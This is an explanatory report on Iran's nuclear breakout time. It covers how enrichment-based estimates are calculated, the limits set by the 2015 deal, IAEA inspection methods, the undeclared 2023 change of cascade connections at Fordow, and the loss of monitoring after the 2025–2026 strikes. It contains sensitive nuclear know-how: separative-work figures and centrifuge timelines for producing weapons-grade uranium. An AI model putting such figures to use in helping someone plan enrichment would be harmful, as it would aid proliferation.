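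Those consequences depend on governments, which can be slow. Outsiders exposed Iran's secret enrichment programme in August 2002. According to the Belfer Center assessment, Iran's non-compliance had been obvious for more than three years when the IAEA's board formally found it in late 2005. The board was dealing with past violations and hoped for a negotiated settlement, so a state caught enriching to weapons grade would presumably get a faster reaction, but even a reaction a hundred times faster would have taken eleven days.

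"Largely ineffective" is too strong as a general verdict on inspections, and Wood and his co-authors apply it only to states with enough enrichment capacity. Inspections can work against a plant that changes over in days if the production that follows takes months. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could have switched its centrifuges as quickly as any others, but it had so few of them, and so little enriched uranium, that American officials expected a breakout to take a year. Inspections work badly when a state has both a large plant and a large stock of enriched uranium.

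The argument also rests more on physics and calculation than on experience. No country is known to have made its first bomb by switching a centrifuge plant under safeguards. North Korea is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have violated it and built a bomb, and its first weapons used plutonium from a reactor. Pakistan used centrifuges but never joined the treaty. Iraq, Libya and Iran broke the rules on enrichment by hiding equipment and experiments, at a time when none of them had a large declared plant to switch. Since then, only Iran has come close to testing the argument, with a declared programme that could have produced weapons-grade uranium within days. According to US government estimates from before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had that capability for years and did not use it.

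## How is breakout time estimated, and why do the estimates differ?

To estimate breakout time, an analyst calculates the separative work needed to turn a country's uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, divides that by the work the country's centrifuges can do in a month, and adds time for setup and possible problems. The analyst gets some of the inputs from inspectors' reports and must use judgment for the rest.

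In early 2020, two groups used the same IAEA data to estimate Iran's breakout time. The Wisconsin Project, which runs Iran Watch, calculated at least 2.3 months. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, by Albright and Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security, put it at 3.8 months.

### How much material

Analysts disagree about how much uranium is enough for a bomb. The IAEA uses 25 kg of contained uranium-235, which is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The Institute uses 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium by total weight, which contains about 22.5 kg of uranium-235. The Wisconsin Project uses 20 kg, including an allowance for losses in manufacture.

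Enrichment work is proportional to the amount of material required, so using the Institute's figure instead of the IAEA's shortens an estimate by 10%, and using the Wisconsin Project's shortens it by 28%.

The number of bombs a stock could supply also depends on how much uranium each bomb is assumed to need. Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in May 2025, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, according to the Israeli think tank INSS (2025). Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, assume 33.6 kg of this material per weapon, so the same stock would be enough for twelve.

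### What the state starts with

The starting material has a much larger effect. In a 2021 article for the Washington Institute, Henderson found that a hypothetical plant doing 6,000 SWU a year could turn 19.75% enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in one month. His figures for the work per kilogram, combined with the IAEA's benchmark, also give the times for two other starting materials.

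| Starting material | Work for one bomb | Time at 6,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 4,700 SWU | 9.5 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | about 1,800 SWU | 3.5 months |
| Enriched to 19.75% | about 500 SWU | 1 month |

The stock also has to be big enough. Albright and Burkhard calculated that making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 900 kg of uranium gas enriched to 4.5%, or 1,250 kg enriched to 3.5%. A state with less has to make up the difference from natural uranium, which is slow. In February 2020, Iran had about 1,110 kg of usable gas, enough at 4.5% but not at 3.5%. The IAEA had reported most of it only as enriched "up to" 4.5%, so outsiders could not be sure whether Iran had enough. Albright and Burkhard calculated a breakout time of 3.5 months if the gas was enriched to 4.5% and 4.6 months if it was enriched to 3.5%, including set-up time in both cases.

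### Machines, set-up and breakdowns

Doubling the number of centrifuges roughly halves the breakout time. Heinonen's 2015 fact sheet for the Washington Institute compares the roughly 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges that Iran was then running with the about 18,000 it had installed. With 9,000, Iran would need six to seven months to produce a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, or three months from uranium already enriched to 3.5%. With 18,000, it would need about three months from natural uranium, or four to six weeks from 3.5% uranium.

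The output of each centrifuge matters just as much, and analysts often have to guess it. In 2013 the Institute and the University of Virginia modelled a hypothetical secret plant with 3,000 of Iran's IR-2m centrifuges, starting from uranium enriched to 3.5%. Breakout would take 2.2 months if each centrifuge did 5 SWU a year, and 4.5 months if each did 3. IAEA data later indicated an output of about 3.6 SWU a year per centrifuge.

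The older IR-1 is better understood. The United States had its own cascade of IR-1s for testing its assumptions, according to a New York Times report that the Arms Control Association cites.

Analysts also have to decide which machines to count. A country may have some that are running, some that are installed but idle, and some in storage that it could bring back during the breakout. Analysts who don't know what exists have no basis for an estimate. After the June 2025 strikes, the Institute did not publish one, for the first time in over 15 years, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

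Set-up time affects short estimates proportionally more than long ones. Including it added twelve days to one of Albright and Burkhard's estimates, raising it from 3.1 months to 3.5. Adding twelve days to a one-week estimate would nearly triple it.

Breakdowns and inefficiency are harder to quantify. The usual formula describes an ideal cascade, and Henderson warns that perfect performance is unlikely even without the sabotage that Iran's programme has suffered. Albright and Burkhard think that simple ideal-cascade calculations seriously underestimate the time a programme like Iran's would need, so they lengthen their estimates to match computer simulations of Iranian cascades and data from the real ones. They don't add every delay Iran has had, because they want a "realistic worst case", the shortest time that fits what is known about the programme. The Wisconsin Project calls its figure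 a theoretical minimum, which assumes that every machine runs continuously.

This accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates for February 2020. If the Wisconsin Project had used a threshold of 25 kg instead of 20 kg, its estimate would have risen from 2.3 months to 2.9. The remaining 0.9 months comes from Albright and Burkhard's allowances for inefficiency and for the possibility that the stock was too weak. Unlike the Wisconsin Project, they also assumed that Iran would bring back 1,000 stored IR-2m centrifuges. Without that assumption, the gap would have been wider. Their estimate of 3.8 months is the midpoint between a low figure that excludes set-up time and a high figure that includes it. If both figures had included set-up time, the midpoint would have been about four months.

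### How the 2015 deal aimed for a year

Negotiators of the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), worked backwards from the breakout time they wanted to the limits that would produce it. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, promised to lengthen Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", as the think tank FPRI (2015) noted. American officials thought a year would be long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response, according to the Washington Institute.

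The limits below come from an outline the White House published in April 2015 and from *Uranium*, a chapter in the Belfer Center's guide to the deal. The limits on machines were to last ten years, and those on the stock and the enrichment level were to last fifteen.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104, all IR-1s |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 9,900 | 5,060 |
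| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Highest enrichment allowed | no agreed long-term limit | 3.67% |
| Estimated breakout time | 2 to 3 months | about a year |

A simplified model in *Coming Up Short*, an online essay from Strategic Simplicity, can show why the deal needed to limit both machines and material. In the model, making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, plus 1,000 SWU to enrich it further. Each kilogram of the 3.67% material takes 4.7 SWU to make from natural uranium. A state with only 300 kg must first make the other 700 kg, which takes 3,290 SWU and brings the total to 4,290.

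Dividing these totals by two levels of capacity, one close to what Iran had installed before the deal and one close to what the deal allowed, gives four cases:

| | At least 1,000 kg in stock | Only 300 kg in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 SWU a year | 0.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 5,000 SWU a year | 2.4 months | 10.3 months |

Either limit alone would have left Iran within three months of a bomb's worth of material, but both together lengthen the time to more than ten months. These times cannot serve as forecasts because they leave out set-up, breakdowns and any machines Iran might add. The official estimate for the period before the deal was two to three months, far longer than the 0.7 months in the table, mainly because Iran's cascades worked much less well than an ideal plant.

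The essay calculates the timeline month by month, assuming that Iran adds two cascades each month. Iran then has its 1,000 kg after seven months and needs just under two more months to finish the enrichment. Including time to rearrange the machines brings the total closer to a year, though this step is, by the essay's own description, partly hand-waving. The official estimate was better supported by the observed performance of the IR-1, which was several times below its theoretical capacity, and by the layout of the cascades at Natanz, which did not suit high enrichment.

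Critics doubted the one-year figure from the start. Early in 2015, when reporters expected a limit of 6,500 machines, Heinonen calculated that breakout would take nine months starting from natural uranium, or seven to eight if Iran also kept 500 kg of low-enriched gas. The final deal allowed only 5,060 machines to enrich uranium, fewer than he had expected. At the 1 SWU a year he assumed for each machine, breakout from natural uranium would have taken almost exactly twelve months.

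The stored centrifuges caused a more serious dispute. The deal let Iran keep its 1,000 IR-2ms in storage under IAEA monitoring. Albright and Burkhard calculated a breakout time of 12.4 months if Iran brought back only its stored IR-1s, as the US Department of Energy assumed, and seven to eight months if it brought back the IR-2ms as well. They thought Iran would use its better machines early in a breakout. Iran's later behaviour gives this view some support, since it put a cascade of IR-2ms back into operation soon after it began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. "About a year" was therefore a defensible but optimistic estimate.

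It was also temporary. In 2016 the Associated Press obtained Iran's confidential plan for the later years of the deal, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quotes it at length. Between years 11 and 13, Iran would have replaced its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 better machines and raised its capacity from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 12,500. The Institute estimated that breakout time would then fall to four months. The plan contradicts the Arms Control Association's earlier statement that Iran's overall capacity would stay the same in those years. For year 15, some contributors to *Uranium* expected a breakout time of two to three months and others expected a few weeks.

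### From twelve months to less than one week

Iran's breakout time began to fall after Iran started to exceed the deal's limits in mid-2019, not when the United States left the deal in May 2018. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, later told Congress that it had been about 12 months in 2018, according to a report carried by KEYT, and the US director of national intelligence gave a similar figure in January 2019.

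The figure of about three months for February 2021 comes from Levite's *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (2021). The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that a State Department official gave in March 2022. The Institute's figure for September 2023 comes from The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023), and the last figure in the table comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025).

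| Date | Who made or gave the estimate | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | the Institute | at least 1.0 to 1.6 months |
| February 2015 | John Kerry, secretary of state | about 2 months |
| April 2015 | The White House | 2 to 3 months |
| January 2016 | US government | about 12 months |
| February 2020 | Wisconsin Project | at least 2.3 months |
| February 2020 | Albright and Burkhard | 3.8 months |
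| June 2020 | Arms Control Association | 3 to 6 months |
| February 2021 | Levite | about 3 months |
| March 2022 | State Department official | as little as one week |
| 2023 | Colin Kahl, Pentagon | about 12 days |
| September 2023 | the Institute | 12 days |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | probably less than one week |

Iran's breakout time fell from twelve months to about three because Iran had more low-enriched uranium and had begun to use better centrifuges. Its stock, counting only the uranium in the gas, grew from about 200 kg under the deal to 1,021 kg in February 2020. By mid-2021 Iran had also deployed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges, which enriched uranium three to five times faster than the old ones, by what Levite calls a conservative assessment.

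The drop from months to days came mostly from higher enrichment. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Producing enough uranium for a bomb then required about a tenth of the work it would have taken starting from reactor fuel. Iran's centrifuge capacity grew by a similar factor. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that the machines operating at Natanz and Fordow in May 2025 had a capacity of about 47,000 SWU a year, nearly twelve times that of the 5,060 permitted IR-1s under the same assumptions about output per machine.

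The estimates rose from one week in 2022 to twelve days in 2023, though Iran was no further from a bomb. The State Department's "as little as one week" was a lower limit. The Institute's estimate of twelve days assumed that Iran would use 40 kg of its 60% uranium and only a few advanced cascades, not the whole programme. When enrichment takes so little time, the estimate depends largely on how much of the plant the analyst assumes a state would switch over.

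The Defense Intelligence Agency attributed its figure to several Iranian actions. Some of them, such as building a larger and more highly enriched uranium stock and expanding the Fordow plant, shorten breakout time. The agency also listed Iran's production of small amounts of uranium metal and its restrictions on inspectors. These don't speed up enrichment, but they are part of a broader account of how Iran had come closer to a weapon.

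The breakout time for one bomb also misses much of the change in Iran's capacity. In early 2020, the Wisconsin Project estimated that Iran would need 2.3 months to make enough material for one bomb but at least 3.5 years for five, because its enriched stock would run out after the first. By May 2025, Lincy and Milhollin thought that Iran might make enough for five in about a week. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) also shows the effect of the 60% stock. It estimates that Iran could make enough material for almost eight weapons in the first month of a breakout but only about two more in each of the next two months.

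Iran could have shipped its enriched uranium abroad again, as it did under the JCPOA, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* singles out the production of 60% uranium and the wider use of advanced centrifuges as the experience that most undermined a one-year breakout time. According to *Foreign Affairs*, Iran's best centrifuges by June 2025 were about six times as efficient as those of 2015, and Iran could install them faster. State Department officials accepted that breakout time would have been less than a year even if Iran had returned to the deal's limits.

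### Is breakout time a useful measure?

Some critics think breakout time measures a danger that rarely arises. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, looked at the six countries the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden work they should have reported, and none had openly diverted declared material. Acton considered this choice rational, since inspectors would probably notice if even a small amount of enriched uranium left a declared plant.

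The Council for a Livable World, an American arms-control group, does count one breakout, by North Korea. It disagrees with Acton mostly about what the word means. The Council uses it for a state that expels inspectors and then races for a bomb, as North Korea did from 2002, while Acton uses it for a state that diverts material while inspectors are still present.

The lack of precedents is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prospect of a long wait under inspection may have deterred some states. According to *Uranium*, Iran's breakout time might shrink to weeks or days without a deal, which might make breakout a more credible option, though still a risky one. Iran's breakout time did shrink that far, and Iran still did not attempt a breakout, which supports the critics.

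Acton also argued that the focus on breakout was hurting the negotiations. The US government thought Iran would be more likely to use secret sites, yet in late 2014 the talks were stuck on the number of centrifuges at declared ones. Acton wanted the United States to give ground on centrifuges in return for better ways to find secret plants, such as environmental sampling at any publicly accessible place and interviews with Iranian scientists without minders present. Acton believed that Iran's negotiators had little room to move on centrifuges, but five months later they agreed to cut the number installed by two-thirds, so the United States had less need to choose between limiting centrifuges and finding secret plants than it had seemed.

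A cap on declared material can slow the secret route. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges would need at least four months to make one weapon's worth from natural uranium, but only days or weeks if Iran could supply it with uranium already enriched to 20% or 60%. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of secret production in Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service.

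Enriched uranium is not a weapon, so a shorter breakout time does not always mean a shorter time to a bomb. When the JCPOA talks ended, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need a year for the other steps towards a bomb, and assumed that it could take them while it enriched the uranium. A one-year breakout time therefore meant about a year to a bomb. If the other steps still took a year, Iran remained about a year from a bomb even when its breakout time had fallen to a week.

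Estimates for those other steps vary widely. In 2022 a State Department official estimated that they would take about a year, and in 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said "several months." A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 gave about two years for a bomb. Reports also disagree about what American agencies believed before the June 2025 war. Mahoning Matters reported three to six months for the uranium and the bomb together, while Slattery and colleagues gave nine months.

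Defenders of breakout time reply that it covers the last stage at which the outside world can count on a warning. Albright and Burkhard warn that outsiders might learn of later work on the weapon only when the state tests a bomb. Levite, a former senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission, wanted controls on both stages. The JCPOA prohibited work on weapon design, but the parties had never begun monitoring that ban. He argued that proper monitoring could give more than a year of warning, in addition to limits on enrichment.

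Defenders of breakout time as a measure don't need to believe that a state would risk war for a single bomb. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* treats that scenario as close to madness but uses the measure anyway, because the debate about the deal had settled on it. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had been "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". According to the Council for a Livable World, opponents of the deal also used it, to demand a limit on centrifuges so low that Iran would probably refuse.

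The best argument for using breakout time is that it lets analysts compare deals. Assuming 20 kg per bomb instead of 28 shortens the estimate for every deal but usually leaves their ranking unchanged. In the model from Strategic Simplicity, the limits that gave a breakout time of about a year in 2015 would give only four to five months with the machines and installation speed that Iran had reached by 2025. Removing every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium would give six to seven months, if Iran still had new centrifuges on hand or could make them quickly. The model is too crude to settle whether the true figure is five months or seven, but it gives negotiators good reason to think that even a complete ban on enrichment would now give a shorter breakout time than the limited programme they accepted in 2015.

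## Would inspectors notice a rearranged cascade in time?

Inspectors would probably notice a rearranged cascade in time at a declared plant they visit every few days. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades at its Fordow plant five days earlier without telling them. If they visited a plant only once a month, they might learn of such a change too late. They have not been inside an Iranian enrichment plant since June 2025.

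How quickly inspectors must notice depends on the breakout time. A five-day delay hardly matters if a state needs a year to make the material for a bomb, but it is almost half of the twelve days that a Pentagon official estimated for Iran in 2023.

### What inspectors check

Inspection begins with the "design information" that a state must give the IAEA for each plant. This covers the plant's layout, the amount and form of its nuclear material, the route the material takes through the plant and how the operator accounts for it. The state provides the information on a standard IAEA questionnaire, which it must update whenever it plans a change that matters for safeguards. Inspectors check that the answers are complete and then compare them with the plant itself. They also list the equipment that determines what the plant can do.

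The agency uses the design information to decide where to take its measurements. If an operator reconnects its cascades without notice, the agency may be measuring in the wrong places. An undeclared change is therefore a violation even if no uranium has gone missing.

Inspectors also check the plant's accounts by comparing the uranium that entered with what left and what remains, which can expose a series of small removals over many months. Extra checks between full inventories are meant to catch the sudden removal of enough uranium for a bomb.

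A rearranged cascade may not show up in the accounts until it has made prohibited material, so inspectors also need to check the machines. They can enter the cascade halls without advance notice to confirm that nobody is rearranging the equipment. At commercial plants, the IAEA calls this "limited frequency unannounced access". Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, point out that such visits take time and are expensive for both the agency and the operator.

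During visits, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send these swipe samples to laboratories, which measure the enrichment of any microscopic uranium particles they find. A particle enriched above the declared level shows that such uranium was present at some point, but not how much there was. The analysis also takes time.

Continuous enrichment monitors work between inspectors' visits. A detector on the outside of a pipe measures radiation from the uranium-235 in the gas to determine how much of that isotope is present. Pressure and temperature readings give the total amount of gas, and dividing the amount of uranium-235 by that total gives the enrichment. In January 2016, the IAEA announced a monitor of this kind to check Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal.

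Goldston and his co-authors wanted to combine these monitors with scales that weigh the uranium cylinders and automatic stations that measure what the cylinders contain. The three instruments together would track uranium through a plant almost in real time. In 2016 the enrichment monitors were just coming into use, and developers were still working on the scales and stations.

They wanted automatic instruments because a large plant could produce weapons material faster than inspectors could plausibly visit. In their idealised calculation, a commercial plant that fuels about 30 reactors could make enough for nine bombs a day for as long as its stock of reactor fuel lasted. More realistic assumptions roughly halve that rate, but even weekly visits would still be much too late. With instruments, the agency could learn within hours or days that something was wrong and send inspectors.

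Using monitors to alert inspectors to a rearranged cascade only works if false alarms are extremely rare. Suppose a large plant has 24 monitors and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. Inspectors would face about nine false alarms a year, and they might start to treat the next alarm as another fault.

The instruments would also benefit operators, who could ship a cylinder of reactor fuel once a machine had verified it, instead of waiting for an inspector. Less enriched uranium would then sit at the plant, and a smaller stock lengthens breakout time.

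### How quickly the IAEA aims to find out

According to IAEA guidance quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, for detection to be "timely," the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. The conversion time is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn a given material into finished metal components for a bomb.

The table sets the IAEA's conversion times beside its traditional goals for detection.

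| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| HEU metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| HEU in compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| HEU in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| LEU and natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Each goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time in its row. For highly enriched uranium it is longer, so a state as well prepared as the IAEA assumes could finish the components before the next monthly check. A first-time bomb maker is unlikely to be that well prepared, which makes the monthly goal look more reasonable.

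The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium is harder to defend at a large centrifuge plant. It assumes that a state would need 3 to 12 months to enrich the material and make the components, which is realistic for a state with a few thousand early machines. But a commercial plant could finish the enrichment in days, so a yearly check on its reactor fuel would give almost no warning of breakout. Inspectors have to rely on the visits to the cascade halls and the monitors for that warning.

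The IAEA no longer relies on one timetable for every state. It works out how each state could get material for a bomb and sets a target for each route, such as a given probability of detecting a diversion within a given period. It may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

The value of frequent visits is easy to calculate if they come at random and inspectors always notice a change when they arrive:

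chance of at least one visit = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the breakout, T is the average time between visits and e is about 2.718. For a twelve-day breakout, the chance that inspectors arrive before the end is 33% if visits average one a month, 82% if they average one a week, and 91% if they average one every five days. These figures overstate the chance of detection in time, because they count a visit on the eleventh day as a success even though it would leave governments only one day to respond.

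### The change at Fordow

Equipment called modified sub-headers at the underground Fordow plant already worried Western governments in 2022. The sub-headers make it quicker and easier to switch a cascade between enrichment levels, according to Arab News' *Iran escalates enrichment with adaptable machines at Fordow, IAEA reports* (2022). Iran would have to tell the IAEA about a switch. If it did not, the agency might not notice for some time, because inspectors verified the cascades' output only after a delay.

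Iran followed the rules when it first used the equipment. The IAEA's *Iran Begins Operating Cascade of IR-6 Centrifuges with Modified Sub-Headers at Fordow* (2022) reports that on 6 July 2022, Iran told the agency it planned to feed uranium enriched to 5% into a cascade with modified sub-headers and enrich it to 20%. Inspectors went to the plant that day, confirmed that the cascade matched the declaration and adjusted their safeguards measures. Iran started feeding in uranium the next day, and two days later inspectors verified that it was doing what it had said.

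In November 2022, Iran declared that two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, 332 machines in all, would now work together to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. One of the two had the modified sub-headers. Inspectors confirmed on 22 November that the cascades were connected as declared, and three days later the IAEA told Iran that it intended to inspect the plant more often and more thoroughly.

Two months later Iran changed the connections again, this time without saying so. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

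| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Inspectors made an unannounced visit. Later that day, Iran changed how the two cascades were connected. |
| 21 January | Inspectors made another unannounced visit and found the change. |
| 22 January | Inspectors took swipe samples. |
| 23 January | The IAEA told Iran in a letter that it should have declared the change in advance. |
| 25 January | Iran handed over an updated questionnaire, and inspectors checked the plant against it. |
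| 1 February | The IAEA's director general reported the change to the agency's board. |
| 3 February | France, Germany, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement. |
| 28 February | The IAEA reported what the swipe samples had shown. |

The plant was still taking in uranium enriched to up to 5% and producing uranium enriched to up to 60%, as Iran had declared. But Iran had connected the cascades in a way that was "substantially different" from the one it declared in November, and inspectors had to go and look at the equipment to discover this.

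The IAEA considered this inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement, and its director general warned that it undermined the agency's ability to adapt its safeguards to the plant. A state must declare such a change in advance so that inspectors can adjust their measures first, as they had in July.

Iran gave two defenses that are hard to reconcile. It claimed to have made the change in error, an explanation the four Western governments rejected as "inadequate", according to World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*. But its foreign ministry said that the November 2022 questionnaire had already covered every mode of enrichment at Fordow, so there was nothing new to report. If that was true, Iran had made no error. The updated questionnaire Iran supplied on 25 January, however, suggests that the old one did not describe the new connections.

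More seriously, the swipe samples contained particles of uranium enriched to as much as 83.7%, far above the declared 60% and close to weapons grade. Iran told the IAEA that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred during the transition, according to PBS's *UN report says uranium particles enriched up to 83.7 percent found*. FDD's *Iran Enriched Uranium to Near Atomic-Weapons Grade, IAEA Confirms* (2023), from a Washington think tank, notes that inspectors saw no stockpile at that level.

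Iran's explanation is plausible, because a cascade's output can vary while it settles after a change. The particles could also have come from a brief, deliberate test. Inspectors can tell from them that Iran briefly enriched some uranium to 83.7%, but not whether it meant to.

### Was five days fast enough?

For those two cascades alone, an inspector who arrived on the fifth day would have been in time. Goldston calculated that IR-6 machines at another Iranian plant each delivered 5.2 SWU a year. At that rate, the 332 machines in the two cascades would deliver about 1,700 SWU a year and would need about a month to turn 60% uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, so most of the work would have remained on the fifth day.

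The whole Iranian programme was much faster, with a breakout time of twelve days, so detection after five would leave seven days to respond. Governments would also need to be told, and the director general's formal report came 16 days after the change, four days after a twelve-day breakout would have ended. The IAEA would surely have reported it sooner if it had found weapons-grade production under way, but inspectors and governments would still have needed some of those seven days to confirm the finding and agree on a response.

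The delay was five days because Iran made the change on the day of one visit and inspectors noticed it at the next. If they had come back a month later, the change could have gone unnoticed for that long. The case is therefore good evidence for frequent unannounced inspections, but weak evidence about how quickly inspectors would notice a change at a plant they rarely visit.

### What governments did about it

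The four Western governments responded to the Fordow change by calling on Iran to meet its obligations and accept closer monitoring. The IAEA stepped up its inspections, but by 1 February it was still discussing other measures it considered necessary.

A reprimand can also backfire. In November 2024, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

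On 12 June 2025 the board formally found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, because it had not cooperated over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Action by the Council is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any such action. When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council did impose sanctions.

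Iran's violations have led to statements, sanctions and diplomatic deadlock, and the board's finding in 2025 came a day before a war. Better inspections can lead to an earlier response, but they have much less influence on what that response will be.

### Losing sight of the centrifuges

Iran began restricting inspectors' access long before the bombing. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, including ones a state has not declared as nuclear facilities. Iran also ended the IAEA's access to its workshops for making, assembling and testing centrifuges.

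In the same month, Iran stopped following a rule that requires states to declare a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. The original version let states wait until about 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities that does not follow the newer version, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

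At first this did little harm to estimates of breakout time in the strict sense, because inspectors were still visiting the declared plants and could count the machines there. But they could no longer tell how many others existed. Iran must have made at least 13,345 advanced centrifuges between February 2021 and May 2025, because that many appeared at its declared plants. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran had made 10% more and stored them elsewhere, it would have had over 1,300 machines that inspectors had never seen, but nobody outside Iran knows whether it did.

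### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but had to cancel because Israel began attacking Iran that morning. The United States bombed three nuclear sites in Iran on 22 June.

The attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at the known plants and left "no identifiable route" to producing weapons-grade uranium there, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, as reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

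The bombing also ended the inspections. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks started, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. As the attacks began, Iran had told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and that it would explain those measures later. The bombing therefore made breakout at the known plants far harder, but it also made it difficult to know what Iran still had.

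In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In November the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the agreement void the same day.

By early 2026 the IAEA was relying on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Inspectors could not tell what the activity was, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026), and satellite images cannot measure the uranium inside a tunnel. On 28 February, the day after the IAEA reported this activity, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its few remaining inspections.

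Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in June. That month, after an interim agreement between the United States and Iran, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi indicated that they would also visit the enrichment sites. Iran said this would happen only after a final deal, according to the headline of AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Iran's president said much the same in September.

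### The plant that inspectors cannot find

According to its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex that the United States bombed. Grossi has said that much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is probably there too.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) also places the plant in the tunnels. It infers from the IAEA's wording that Iran had built part of it before June 2025 but had probably not installed centrifuges. Only a visit could confirm this. The IAEA has offered to start by examining the design documents in Tehran, but Iran has not agreed.

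Iran declared the Isfahan plant, so it formally counts towards Iran's breakout time. But inspectors have never seen the plant and cannot find it, so they cannot detect a change there and would get no more warning than from a secret plant.

The IAEA has lost track of the uranium as well. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, all but 8 kg of which the agency had verified. It can no longer provide information about the size, composition or whereabouts of any of it. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. By November 2026, inspectors had therefore missed about 17 checks in a row.

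On 19 November, the four Western governments told the board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stock, Murphy reports. The term means an unbroken chain of measurements, seals and records that shows where the material has been. Once the chain breaks, inspectors who resume their visits also have to find and measure the uranium again, then work out whether any is missing.

Iran says it will resume inspections when conditions allow, but that it cannot discuss them while the American president is threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also worries that information given to inspectors could leak. These concerns are understandable after two bombing campaigns. The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and the Western governments say there is no technical obstacle to a visit. While the dispute lasts, nobody can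 rule out that Iran has moved the material.

### From under a month to several years

Analysts' estimates of Iran's breakout time differed modestly before the strikes. Afterward, Iran Watch's estimates for a small arsenal ranged from less than a month to several years.

Unlike breakout times, these estimates cover enough material for five bombs and assume that Iran would do the work at secret sites, since its known plants are in ruins. Iran Watch calculated the minimum time for sites of three sizes and for three kinds of starting material.

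| Starting material | 3,132 centrifuges | 1,566 centrifuges | 1,044 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched up to 60% | 15 days | 29 days | 45 days |
| Enriched up to 5% | 5 months | 10 months | 15.5 months |
| Natural uranium | 16 months | 33 months | 50 months |

The slowest case takes about a hundred times as long as the fastest, and most of the difference comes from the starting material, not the number of centrifuges. Iran would not need its whole stock for the fast route, because half of its uranium enriched to 60% would be enough for five bombs.

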